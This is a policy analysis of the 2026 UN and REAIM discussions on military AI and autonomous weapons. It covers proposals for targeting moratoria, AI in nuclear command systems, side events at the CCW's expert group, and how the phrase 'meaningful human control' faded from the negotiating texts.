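For the sessions on concepts and trends, UNODA invited a Chinese academic, a researcher from the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy and a director of HAVELSAN, a Turkish defence company. The definition of "military domain" can determine, for instance, whether the discussion covers police and border guards. UNODA's agenda mentions neither. Human Rights Watch's briefing mentions borders once, citing Roborder, a European Union project for a border protection tool that flies drones in swarms. An army could use the same drones and software, so a definition based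 on who operates them would cover only some of their uses.

Michael Karimian of Microsoft was one of the two speakers in the session on design. Engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional program will never exceed a certain limit. Human Rights Watch says such proofs are hard to apply to systems whose outputs are probabilities, so developers rely on simulations and field trials. These tests show only some of the ways a system can fail.

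On 16 June, a legal adviser from the ICRC and Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, introduced the session on deployment. According to Klare, many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement, which could cause unnecessary civilian deaths or unintended escalation.

Most governments will buy military AI rather than develop it. In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, a paper based on her remarks that afternoon, Argüello (2026) writes that a state may think it is acquiring a capability when it is "importing dependency". Suppose a small country buys targeting software and spends six months testing it. If the supplier then installs an update remotely, the country is using a version it hasn't tested. In a war, the supplier's government might also order the supplier to cut off the service.

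Argüello wants buyers to find out which country's laws bind the supplier, who can see the data, who controls updates, and whether the buyer may inspect the system and end the contract. She also suggests that governments keep an inventory of the models and data they use, as nuclear operators do with nuclear material, and set up contact points for reporting serious incidents. Governments could do all this without revealing how well their weapons work. These measures would help a government find out what it has bought, though a small country may lack the bargaining power to get the contract she describes.

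In the session on other technologies, Privacy International said in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that military AI no longer depends only on traditional intelligence. Joris and colleagues complain that delegations treated data as a neutral raw material. If a security service collects the movements of every mobile phone in a city in peacetime and an army later uses them to choose targets, lawyers could ask whether each strike was lawful under IHL and whether the service had any right to collect the data. The second question belongs to human rights law, which most delegations mentioned but few discussed in detail.

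The 17 June session on proposed norms lasted only an hour. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR said that governments should build on the rules they already have for AI in general. Joris and colleagues agree, and cite the European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and General Assembly resolution 78/265.

These texts are a weaker foundation than they seem. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, the Council of Europe convention leaves out national defence, and resolution 78/265 concerns AI in the "non-military domain". Governments would have to agree to extend principles that they deliberately limited to civilian life. They kept the same limit in November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, adopted a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. That text expressly excludes military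 use, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

But a government needs no new agreement to apply human rights law to a database it compiles in peacetime. Joris and colleagues have a stronger argument here, because research, purchasing and data collection mostly happen outside battle.

### Should armed forces stop using AI to choose targets?

The proposals in Geneva ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Klare reports that participants agreed on none of them and that Russia's representative firmly opposed binding measures.

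Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for governments to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force, and for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until armed forces stopped using unreliable data or data collected in violation of human rights, and kept the speed and number of decisions within what a human operator can handle. Their systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, which the GGE's final report on LAWS does not require.

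Privacy International made a similar proposal in *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) and extended it to industry, calling on companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force until international rules and safeguards exist. On the first day of the meeting, more than 200 groups and individual advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. They argued that a "human in the loop" cannot prevent the deadly consequences of AI's speed and may amount to rubber-stamping, according to CounterVortex's *Civil society call to end AI in warfare*.

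The example of the two officers supports that criticism, but a moratorium would be hard to define. A program might circle every lorry in a video, and an analyst might then spend half an hour working out which ones carry ammunition. An army could say it based the decision on the analyst's work, not the program's. A campaigner could answer that the analyst never looked at the vehicles the program missed. A moratorium would also be hard to verify, because inspecting the site of a strike would not show whether software had proposed the target.

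Some defenders of military AI would object that a halt could lead to more civilian deaths, because a program that warns an officer about a hospital next to the target is also a targeting aid. The campaigners' wording might allow such a program, since a warning is hardly the basis for choosing a target, but an army would want to be sure that the halt covered the program before switching it off.

Limits on workload would be easier to apply. If a full check takes 20 minutes, an army could forbid an officer to approve more than 18 targets in a six-hour shift and record how long each check took. Human Rights Watch's condition about what operators can handle suggests a similar limit. The organization also asks governments to develop common practices for testing, legal reviews and investigations after attacks. The Asser Institute wants governments to clarify what extra precautions the law requires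 when a commander uses decision support. Governments could discuss these questions without first agreeing to stop using the technology, so they are more likely to come up at the next talks than a moratorium is.

### Where should the talks continue?

Most states at the meeting wanted a new UN process open to every country, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Many saw an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join, as the obvious choice. Several thought it should focus on particular topics, such as how to design responsible systems or how armed forces could reassure each other about their use of AI.

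China supported a new process and criticised the absent United States for weak oversight of its AI companies. Russia said it did not object to a dialogue as long as it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It proposed holding the dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all UN members that makes recommendations by consensus. Just Security describes this suggestion as perhaps "mischievous". Earlier in 2026, the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies there, and the commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods.

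A working group that decided by majority could recommend more but would probably lose the United States and perhaps Russia. Just Security suggests offering to decide by consensus, which might attract both countries but might also leave the group with very little to recommend. The offer might not be enough, since the United States had objected to the UN dealing with the subject at all.

Timing was another difficulty. The First Committee met in October 2026, but the CCW's Review Conference did not decide the future of the LAWS talks until November. Many governments wanted to know that result before committing to another process, partly because small delegations already struggle to attend all the UN's working groups. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed using the months after June to prepare options for the Assembly.

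UNODA's factual summary of the exchanges was meant to inform the committee's decision. Press coverage of the October session focused on the vote on autonomous weapons and does not make clear whether the committee also agreed on a next step for military AI.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea also lead a series of conferences outside the UN, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first took place in The Hague in February 2023, the second in Seoul in September 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia told the June meeting in Geneva that the REAIM process was "destructive".

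The A Coruña text is not binding. It affirms the need for human oversight and calls for risk assessments and thorough testing, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that governments should also document how they make decisions with automated weapons, so that investigators can later determine who was responsible.

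Only 35 states endorsed the summit's agreement on military AI. Ermert puts the number of states represented at 80 and Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* puts it at 85, so a little over 40 per cent endorsed it. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine did, but the United States and China did not. Around 60 states had endorsed the outcome of each earlier summit, including the United States both times and China in 2023.

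A few months before A Coruña, 167 states had voted for resolution 80/58. Those states supported a three-day meeting and some general principles, while governments that endorsed the A Coruña text took on political commitments about their own armed forces, so the two figures measure different kinds of support.

At the summit, Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, questioned the idea that a human must always trigger a weapon. He said that this was no longer true "even for conventional weapon systems", and he wanted rules that define responsibility along the whole chain of command and throughout a system's life. His description is reasonable for some missile defences, but such rules do not answer the campaigners' objection to decision support, because a clear record of who approved 240 targets would not give that person more time to check them.

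The REAIM summits have continued alongside the UN discussions. Kenya announced at the June exchanges that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. According to Just Security, supporters value the summits partly because they bring in companies, which said little at the UN meeting. The United States led a separate political declaration on responsible military AI but has suspended its work on it.

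### AI in nuclear command and control

A country's nuclear command system includes the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the networks that carry the information to its leaders, and the links that transmit their orders. In 2025, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in such systems. The First Committee adopted the draft, A/C.1/80/L.56, on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025).

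The full Assembly adopted it at the same meeting as resolution 80/58, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six of the nine states with nuclear weapons: France, Israel (which has never confirmed that it has any), North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

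The main paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, calls for "human control and oversight" over these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Some of the opponents had already made similar promises. In a 2022 paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they would maintain human control of, and involvement in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

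Governments that voted against the resolution may still oppose letting a machine launch their missiles. The resolution demands human control over the whole command system, whereas Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use the weapons. The 2022 promise falls between the two because it also covers actions that inform that decision. Governments may also be willing to state their own policy but object when the Assembly "demands" it, or when a text links the subject to the elimination of nuclear weapons.

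As in conventional targeting, a human can make the decision and still depend on a system that is wrong. Suppose software that analyses satellite data mistakes sunlight on clouds for the launch of 20 missiles and reports an attack with 97 per cent confidence. A president may have ten minutes to respond. A human would still make the decision, consistent with the understanding between Biden and Xi, but would be relying on a false report that nobody had time to check. To prevent this, officials would need independent evidence, such as radar that does not use the same software, and a rule that no leader acts on one source alone.

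Many participants in the June exchanges stressed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and some warned that AI in the command systems could lead to escalation. At A Coruña, Denise Garcia, a member of the expert commission set up through REAIM, had asked governments to ban all use of AI in those decisions. Her proposal goes further than requiring a human veto. Depending on how governments defined the ban, it could also rule out the satellite software in the example, because a president would use the software's report in deciding.

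## What positions are put forward at side events in Geneva?

While the GGE is in session, campaigners and researchers hold side events in the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in Geneva. These take place before the morning session or during the lunch break, so delegates can attend without missing the formal talks. UNODA's page for the group's 2026 sessions lists three side events for March and four for August and September. One of the seven was a series of four workshops, so there were ten meetings in all.

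Most hosts of side events wanted either to win support for new rules or to help governments work out how existing law applies. The United States, Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye hosted none.

### How a side event comes about

Governments, research institutes, campaigns and foundations can all host side events. For CCW meetings, organisers deal with the Implementation Support Unit, which coordinates the programme. Other treaties in Geneva have similar arrangements. For a July 2026 meeting on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans cluster bombs, organisers could apply until six days beforehand by emailing the convention's *Side Event Request Form* (2026) to its own support unit. On the form, they gave details such as the title and whether the event would be online or in person.

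The host also needs a room. The United Nations' *Session Program* lists UNIDIR in Room XII from 13:00 to 15:00 on 3 March for a 75-minute event. UNODA then adds the title, time and room to the meeting page, often with the host's description or flyer.

Anyone registered for the session can usually walk into a side event. Stop Killer Robots did not ask for replies to its March invitation, and UNIDIR opened its workshops to all GGE delegates on a first-come, first-served basis.

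Side events leave much less of a record than formal sessions. UN Web TV carries the formal sessions, and the United Nations publishes automatic transcripts of them, with a warning that these are not official records. For a side event, UNODA's page normally has only what the host wrote in advance. A UN timetable entry for the September preparatory meeting, *Side Event CCW*, lists a 190-seat room at 9:00 on 9 September but not the host or subject.

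There are exceptions. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) published *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, an account of a side event the Netherlands held at the First Committee in New York, where Robert in den Bosch briefed diplomats on the GGE's work. But for the 2026 events in Geneva, the flyers and descriptions are better evidence of what the hosts wanted to argue than of what delegates asked or thought.

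### The events of 2026

| Purpose | Event | Host | Date and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | Inflection Point at the CCW | Stop Killer Robots | 4 March, 13:15–14:30 |
| Campaigning | Humanitarian and rights concerns unaddressed | Stop Killer Robots | 31 August, 13:15–14:30 |
| Campaigning | Autonomous Weapons Systems: In Conversation with Investors | Stop Killer Robots | 2 September, 13:15–14:45 |
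| Presenting research | Responsible procurement of military AI | SIPRI, with Canada's Department of National Defence | 3 March, 9:00–9:50 |
| Presenting research | "Human Control" at the Crossroads of Governance | PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung | 1 September, 13:15–14:45 |
| Testing law against scenarios | Pre-launch of a field manual on LAWS and IHL | UNIDIR | 3 March, 13:15–14:30 |
| Testing law against scenarios | Four scenario workshops | UNIDIR | 31 August–3 September, 8:30–10:00 |

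The ten meetings lasted about 13 and a half hours in total. UNIDIR's meetings took up more than half of that time, and the campaign's took four hours. A delegate who attended all ten would therefore have spent more time on how the law applies to particular operations than on the case for a treaty.

None of the events was mainly about how one government tests or uses its own weapons. SIPRI's event came closest, because SIPRI issued the invitation jointly with Canada's defence department.

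Press reports on the November Review Conference focus on the negotiations over the mandate and do not describe its side events. Four days before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked governments to ensure that civil society could participate meaningfully throughout.

### Three governments in favour of a treaty

Stop Killer Robots held its March event halfway through the session. Its flyer, *Inflection Point at the CCW* (2026), lists three speakers: George-Wilhelm Gallhofer, disarmament director at Austria's foreign ministry; Husham Ahmed, a counsellor at Pakistan's mission in Geneva; and Cláudio Medeiros Leopoldino, a counsellor in Brazil's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament. Isabelle Jones, who leads the campaign's work with governments, moderated.

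Stop Killer Robots argued that the GGE had found enough common ground in nine years for governments to act at the Review Conference in November. The campaign also launched a briefing paper, *Inflection point at the CCW*, at the event. According to its summary, the paper identifies the main areas of agreement and those that need more work, and describes meetings on the subject outside the CCW.

The campaign had good evidence that many governments were ready, because the number willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text passed 70 that week. In a briefing for the August session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them.

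The evidence for common ground was weaker, since the United States still rejected the term "human control" that week. It could block the text by itself, though the campaign could reply that dozens of other delegations still agreed.

All three speakers came from governments that wanted a treaty, so the panel was a poor test of the campaign's argument. It may have been more useful for persuading undecided delegations. Austria, Pakistan and Brazil have very different security policies, and a diplomat who thought of the treaty as a European project would have seen that it also had support outside Europe.

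By 31 August, the campaign's emphasis had changed. It called its event that day "Humanitarian and rights concerns unaddressed", and the subtitle referred to issues for future negotiations. The campaign can consistently support negotiating on a text it finds incomplete, because negotiators can add what a first draft lacks. But they can also remove things, as the GGE did a few days later when it cut the references to predictability and reliability.

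### Human control begins with the purchase

SIPRI's event on 3 March lasted 50 minutes and ended shortly before the morning session. Netta Goussac presented a report she had co-written on how armed forces buy AI, and a discussion with the audience was to follow.

In the announcement, SIPRI points out that many decisions about human control come before anyone uses a weapon. When a defence ministry buys a system, it specifies how operators will interact with it and has it legally reviewed and tested. The report examines how governments are changing their procurement rules to acquire military AI faster. SIPRI wants them to use the same reforms to meet their legal obligations and keep their promises about responsible AI.

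For the hypothetical radar munition, requiring a radio link in the ministry's original contract would cost very little, but adding one after the factory has built 2,000 munitions could be slow and expensive.

Governments on both sides of the treaty debate could accept this advice, since a ministry can write better contracts without new international law. But each ministry would choose its own requirements, and one in a hurry may see a long test programme as an unwanted delay. Better procurement can improve the weapons of careful governments, but it gives other countries no assurance about the weapons of less careful ones.

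### A manual without answers

A few hours later, in the same room, UNIDIR introduced a publication it then called a field manual. It planned to show delegates some of the scenarios and the legal questions they raise. In an early notice, UNIDIR (2026) called the manual "neutral" and "technical" and promised it for April. It came out on 15 June, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR)*, and by then it was called a "scenario compendium". The new name suits it better, because it leaves the legal conclusions to the reader, while an army's field manual tells soldiers what to do.

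UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) says that governments agree the operational context matters but have spent much less time discussing particular contexts. To address this, the compendium offers 43 of them, on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in civil wars. Each comes with a list of legal questions.

In an invented example of such an exercise, a navy sends an uncrewed boat to patrol a strait and attack enemy minelayers. In clear weather, its camera can recognise a ship 4 kilometres away. The boat approaches at 20 metres per second, so a supervisor on shore has 200 seconds to stop it if it has mistaken a fishing vessel for a minelayer. Then the person running the exercise adds fog. The camera can now recognise ships only within 400 metres, which leaves the supervisor 20 seconds. If a proper check takes a minute, the supervisor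 no longer has time for one.

One lawyer might say that the boat must stop attacking as soon as fog comes in. Another might let it continue if the whole fishing fleet is known to be in harbour. They could still agree on a practical rule, such as making the boat hold fire whenever the camera's range falls below 1,200 metres, the distance the boat covers in a minute.

Earlier UNIDIR research suggests that this kind of agreement is realistic. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that many disagreements about autonomous weapons are older disagreements about IHL that autonomy makes worse. Governments may not be ready to adopt a single interpretation of IHL, but UNIDIR found considerable interest in concrete measures for complying with it.

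This finding is a problem for both sides in the treaty debate. If lawyers already disagree about, for example, how certain an attacker must be that a target is military, neither a protocol on autonomous weapons nor an appeal to existing law will settle the disagreement.

### Is the compendium neutral?

The compendium takes a political position in favour of the two-tier approach recommended by the Secretary-General and others. Its introduction calls the approach a "clear" direction and expresses hope for an international agreement on how to put it into practice. A footnote acknowledges that the approach is not part of the GGE's mandate. A Russian delegate who sees no need for new prohibitions could reasonably object to calling the compendium "neutral".

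Campaigners could object that a catalogue of plausible missions makes autonomous weapons look normal. A reader who works through the 43 operations may begin to ask how to use such a weapon lawfully and stop asking whether anyone should have it. The paper addresses this objection by stating that including a use does not mean endorsing it. It adds that governments can use the exercises to test their policies, and might conclude that a weapon should not be used at all.

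Nine governments and Microsoft funded the study, a mix that does not suggest one camp controls the project. France, Germany and Italy had joined the call for negotiations in September 2025, while the United Kingdom and South Korea had not. The other four governments were Czechia, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. The United States, Russia and China were not among the funders.

The acknowledgements in UNIDIR's publication list 23 experts consulted between September 2025 and January 2026 and another four people who gave legal advice. One of the four, Goussac, presented SIPRI's report on the morning of the pre-launch and had earlier co-written a UNIDIR study on autonomous weapons and IHL. Few people specialise in this field, so a delegate who attends several events may hear views that draw on the same experts and mistake them for independent confirmation.

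In August and September, delegates could try the scenarios at four 90-minute morning workshops. Each workshop covered different scenarios, with little time for detailed legal argument. Even at three scenarios per workshop, the series would have covered only 12 of the 43.

### Lessons from civilian law

On 1 September, the peace organisation PEACEMOMO and the Geneva and Korean offices of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, held an event on what the GGE could learn from laws on civilian AI. A speaker from Stop Killer Robots also took part. The event's title referred to a "retreat from 'meaningful'", a word the GGE's texts had stopped using to describe human control.

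The speakers compared the European Union's AI Act with South Korea's framework law on AI. Both laws have exceptions for defence but require human oversight of some civilian systems. The EU act will require companies to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, resist automation bias and stop them. Software that sorts job applications can count as high-risk. An employer that uses such software to reject candidates could therefore have clearer duties than an army that uses software to select targets.

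The comparison with civilian law is fair as a criticism of vague wording, because the GGE's December text used only "should" for several of the same subjects. It is less helpful as a model for control in combat. A recruiter who doubts the software can reread the application the next day, but a ship's crew may have a few seconds to stop a missile. Civilian regulators can also demand technical documents from a company, whereas armies keep such documents secret. Civilian rules on design and training would transfer most easily, because engineers have time to get things right at those stages.

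### Investors at lunch

The campaign's last event of the year at the GGE, on 2 September, was a conversation with investors. Investors such as pension funds can refuse to buy shares in weapons companies without waiting for a diplomatic agreement.

Investors face the same problem of definition as the GGE. A fund can easily avoid a company that makes only attack drones, but will find it harder to decide about a large technology company that sells image-recognition software to hospitals, car makers and one air force. State-owned arms factories may not need private investors. Shareholder pressure is likely to affect listed companies in countries with active pension funds, and many of those countries' governments already favour some form of regulation.

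### How the formal sessions differ

In the formal sessions, delegates mostly discuss wording. According to Varella, the group spent the first three days of the March session going through the draft text, which the chair had divided into five "boxes", and the last two on his revisions. Belgium's delegation warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" and said that "this bubble we have built" had to produce something that affected the real world.

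Campaigners can also speak in these sessions. On 4 March, the day of the panel with Austria, Pakistan and Brazil, Lauren Barnard of Stop Killer Robots spoke on Box IV, and Jennifer Menninger commented on the expression "chain of human command and control" in Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026). At lunchtime, the campaign asked what governments should do with the whole text in November.

Stop Killer Robots followed the same pattern at the last session, publishing four formal statements between 1 and 3 September, three on numbered paragraphs and one on the new draft report. Formal statements are therefore often more precise about the text than a panel is. Side events give more detail about what happens outside it, such as what a ministry puts in a contract or how a supervisor would stop a boat in fog.

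Campaigners cannot attend every meeting. In March the group held informal consultations without them on Tuesday and Thursday evenings. The chair had held a separate online consultation for observers on 28 January, where he explained his changes to the rolling text (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). At side events, by contrast, campaigners choose the subject and the speakers.

The March session opened two days after the air campaign against Iran began, and Varella's report for Reaching Critical Will discusses the use of AI there and in Gaza. But none of UNODA's seven side event listings names Iran, Gaza or Ukraine. Speakers may still have mentioned them.

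UNIDIR has good reason to prefer general scenarios. A military lawyer can say that an imaginary commander broke the law without accusing an ally, and a government can explain its safeguards without revealing where it uses them. But a scenario contains only the problems its writers thought of. Investigators of a real attack may find others, such as a map that was two years old or a telephone call that nobody answered.

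### Who is missing?

Governments that oppose a treaty can make their case in other ways. Türkiye, for example, submitted one of the five working papers on UNODA's list for the 2026 sessions. These governments can also block a text by objecting to it in the formal session, so they have less to gain from a lunchtime panel than a campaign, which has no vote and has to persuade people.

Their absence still makes the discussion poorer. Russia, for example, could use a side event to present test results supporting its claims about autonomous weapons and take questions from engineers. Opponents could then look for weaknesses in the evidence, which may be one reason no such event took place.

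The listings also name no serving officers or arms manufacturers as speakers. UNIDIR consulted military and technical experts for its compendium, so some of their knowledge reaches delegates in writing. Officers may be unable to discuss how a weapon works, and companies may worry about offending customers. Shortly before the March session, the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to lift its ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons. That might well discourage other suppliers from discussing the subject publicly in Geneva.

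UNIDIR has tried to bring these groups together at its own conferences. In March 2025 it held the two-day Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva, where diplomats could talk to people from companies, armed forces and universities. Such conferences cannot adopt rules, just as side events cannot, but they have more time for technical questions than lunchtime side events do, and companies can attend without appearing to take a side in the negotiation of a particular text.

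Small delegations are also at a disadvantage, because they have little time for side events. Persi Paoli and colleagues write that many states still have no national position on LAWS, or lack the capacity to take part in the talks. Side events could help their diplomats learn the subject, but attending everything can take a full day. On 1 September, it would have meant a breakfast at 8:00, a workshop at 8:30, the formal session for the rest of the morning, an event on civilian law from 13:15 to 14:45, and the afternoon session, which usually runs from 15:00 to 18:00. A diplomat who also covers trade and human rights could rarely spare that much time. UNIDIR plans online briefings, a digital version of the compendium and workshops in individual countries, which may reach these governments more easily than another event in Geneva.

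The listings also do not mention any civilians who have survived an attack. Survivors were important in the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs, where their injuries left no doubt about which weapon had caused them. After a drone strike, the people on the ground usually cannot tell whether a pilot or a computer chose the target.

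## Do side events and informal meetings change formal decisions?

Closed meetings between governments can change formal texts, as the late cuts to the GGE's September 2026 report suggest. The effect of a lunchtime panel or a campaign's briefing paper is much harder to show, because delegates hear the same arguments in several places and seldom explain what persuaded them.

### Five routes into a text

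An idea can travel from an informal meeting to a formal text in at least five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|
| Supplying words | A phrase appears in an outside paper, then in governments' statements, then in a draft, with no earlier source |
| Supplying facts | A delegation cites a fact from a briefing, and its position or the draft changes as a result |
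| Recruiting states to a joint statement | A government signs after a meeting, did not hold the position before, and says the meeting mattered |
| Testing a compromise in private | Delegations dispute a passage before a private meeting and accept it in the formal session afterwards |
| Building a record for a later forum | A later forum reuses work that an earlier one began or could not finish |

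Evidence can inform a debate without changing its outcome. In May 2025 the GGE's chair circulated a background paper describing five loitering munitions. Some delegations wanted to define LAWS as weapons that "identify" targets as well as select and engage them. According to Reaching Critical Will, Austria objected that only one of the five munitions would then count as autonomous. The argument was precise and drew on shared evidence, but "identify" was back in the text by December.

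It is difficult to trace whether side events win new supporters for negotiations. Support for negotiating on the rolling text grew in the same week of March 2026 as the Stop Killer Robots panel, but many of the new states joined through the African Group's statement, which those governments had to agree on among themselves. Diplomats also usually need approval from their capitals to join such a call, so some of the decisions probably came before the panel.

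The best-documented case of one forum influencing another is how autonomous weapons reached the CCW. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on the subject to the Human Rights Council. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States responded by asking for the CCW to take it up. The CCW's parties agreed to do so on 15 November, at a meeting chaired by the French ambassador, who had called for such talks a month earlier. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, also credits Heyns with helping to move the subject onto the CCW's agenda. But he held an official UN post and spoke in a formal debate, and France was ready to act on the idea, advantages that a side event normally lacks.

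### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In April 2013 the British group Article 36, named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, published *Killer Robots*, a critique of British policy. A minister, Lord Astor, had just told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire on the basis of its own sensors, without human approval, if it had properly assessed the requirements of humanitarian law.

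Article 36 concluded that the minister's promise was too vague. Somebody always sets part of a weapon's mission, so almost any weapon is under human control in some sense. The group proposed "meaningful human control over individual attacks" instead, with at least three requirements:

- the operator and planners have enough information about the target area, the reason the system suggested a particular object, and the likely effects;
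- a person takes a positive action to start the attack;
- those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

An attack could include several targets. But the group argued that control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) credits Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control", but parts of the idea were older. Experts convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, had warned in 2010 about the loss of human control over lethal force. In November 2012 the Pentagon had required "appropriate levels of human judgment". Article 36's own contribution was therefore the word "meaningful", the focus on individual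 attacks, and the list of requirements.

### How the phrase reached the CCW

In March 2014 the ICRC held an expert meeting attended by 21 states. *Autonomous weapons* (2014), the ICRC's speech to the CCW's first expert meeting on 13 May, reported that some participants had called for a legal norm requiring and defining meaningful human control. Article 36's *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) asked states to make such control an explicit legal requirement. Maya Brehm of Article 36 presented the idea at a lunchtime side event the next day.

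Norway had already used the phrase "meaningful human control" in its opening statement. Heyns and the roboticist Noel Sharkey also used it in the formal meeting, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*. The chair's draft report noted that delegations had described the notion as useful in "many interventions" and that others wanted further study.

The draft report is good evidence that a campaign group's phrase had entered diplomatic language within 13 months, but it does not show what the side event contributed. Within a few days, delegates could have picked up the phrase from a briefing paper, a formal statement, an invited expert, the ICRC or the side event itself.

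The phrase "meaningful human control" lost some of its content as it spread. UNIDIR observed in 2014 that people were already leaving out "over individual attacks". Some meant control over weapon systems. A navy could claim that kind of control because it had tested a missile thoroughly, even if nobody decided on each attack. UNIDIR thought the idea had intuitive appeal without a precise definition and might not need one, since humanitarian law does not define "unnecessary suffering" either. The vagueness probably helped the phrase gain support, because governments with different policies could all endorse it.

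In April 2016 Human Rights Watch (2016) told delegates that agreement was emerging on meaningful human control. Richard Moyes of Article 36 spoke at that month's formal expert meeting, and the group supplied a background paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). The campaign was still holding side events about the phrase two years later, including one on 12 April 2018 about how people could keep control of individual attacks in all circumstances, according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018). But an annex to the GGE's 2018 report, quoted in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), listed meaningful human control among concepts still to be "further elaborated and clarified".

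### How "meaningful" dropped out

| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Article 36 paper | "Meaningful human control over individual attacks" |
| May 2014 | Chair's draft report | "Meaningful human control", as a notion that could be useful |
| November 2019 | CCW guiding principles | "Human–machine interaction" |
| July 2024 | Rolling text | "Context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" |
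| November 2024 | Rolling text | "Context-appropriate human control and judgement", with a ban on using LAWS that operate without it |
| December 2025 | Rolling text | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", without that ban |
| September 2026 | GGE report | "Control and human judgement" |

The July 2024 wording comes from Article 36 (2024). That version also treated a weapon as autonomous if it needed only "nominal human input" after activation. At the GGE's first session that year, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy had warned governments about "nominal human control", according to GCSP (2024). The centre may have influenced the draft, but its earlier warning and the shared word "nominal" are weak evidence of that, especially as campaigners had similar concerns.

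*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that the United States prefers "judgment" because "control" could suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the GGE's formula, which combines the two nouns. Austria and Belgium supported the formula in May 2025 but would have preferred "meaningful", according to Reaching Critical Will. Another delegation preferred "involvement" but accepted the formula, according to a United Nations transcript.

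Some military researchers welcome the move away from the older phrase, "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the concept assumes people will micromanage machines. Many Western armed forces tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to work out how, and the paper calls for a similar approach to autonomous systems. This helps explain why armed forces might dislike the phrase, but not why the GGE replaced it.

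Losing one adjective may not matter much. Article 36 itself told the May 2025 consultation that both formulas were "overarching shorthand" for more specific obligations. Human Rights Watch likewise told the chair, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), that the substance mattered more than the term.

In substance, Article 36 got some of what it asked for in 2013. The December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS covers accountability, and its passages on anticipating effects and training operators cover part of the requirement on information. Its sentence on human-set target parameters also matches Article 36's argument that setting parameters is not enough.

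The December text omits the requirement for a person to start each attack, so one launch can lead to several strikes without another human decision. It also omits the ban on using LAWS without adequate control, although Article 36 (2025) had said in early 2025 that the combination of a duty and a ban had "wide support". Most of what the group had added to existing policy was therefore weakened or removed. The general commitment to human control survived, but Britain had already made it before the paper appeared.

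### What the chair did with advice

The chair dated his drafts, so readers can compare them with what participants had requested. On 28 May 2025, governments and observers met online to discuss a new version of the rolling text. Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United States supported putting "identify" back into the characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Article 36 and the ICRC opposed it. The ICRC warned that if "identify" meant choosing a target in advance, a task mostly done by people, the characterisation could exclude most of the weapons of concern.

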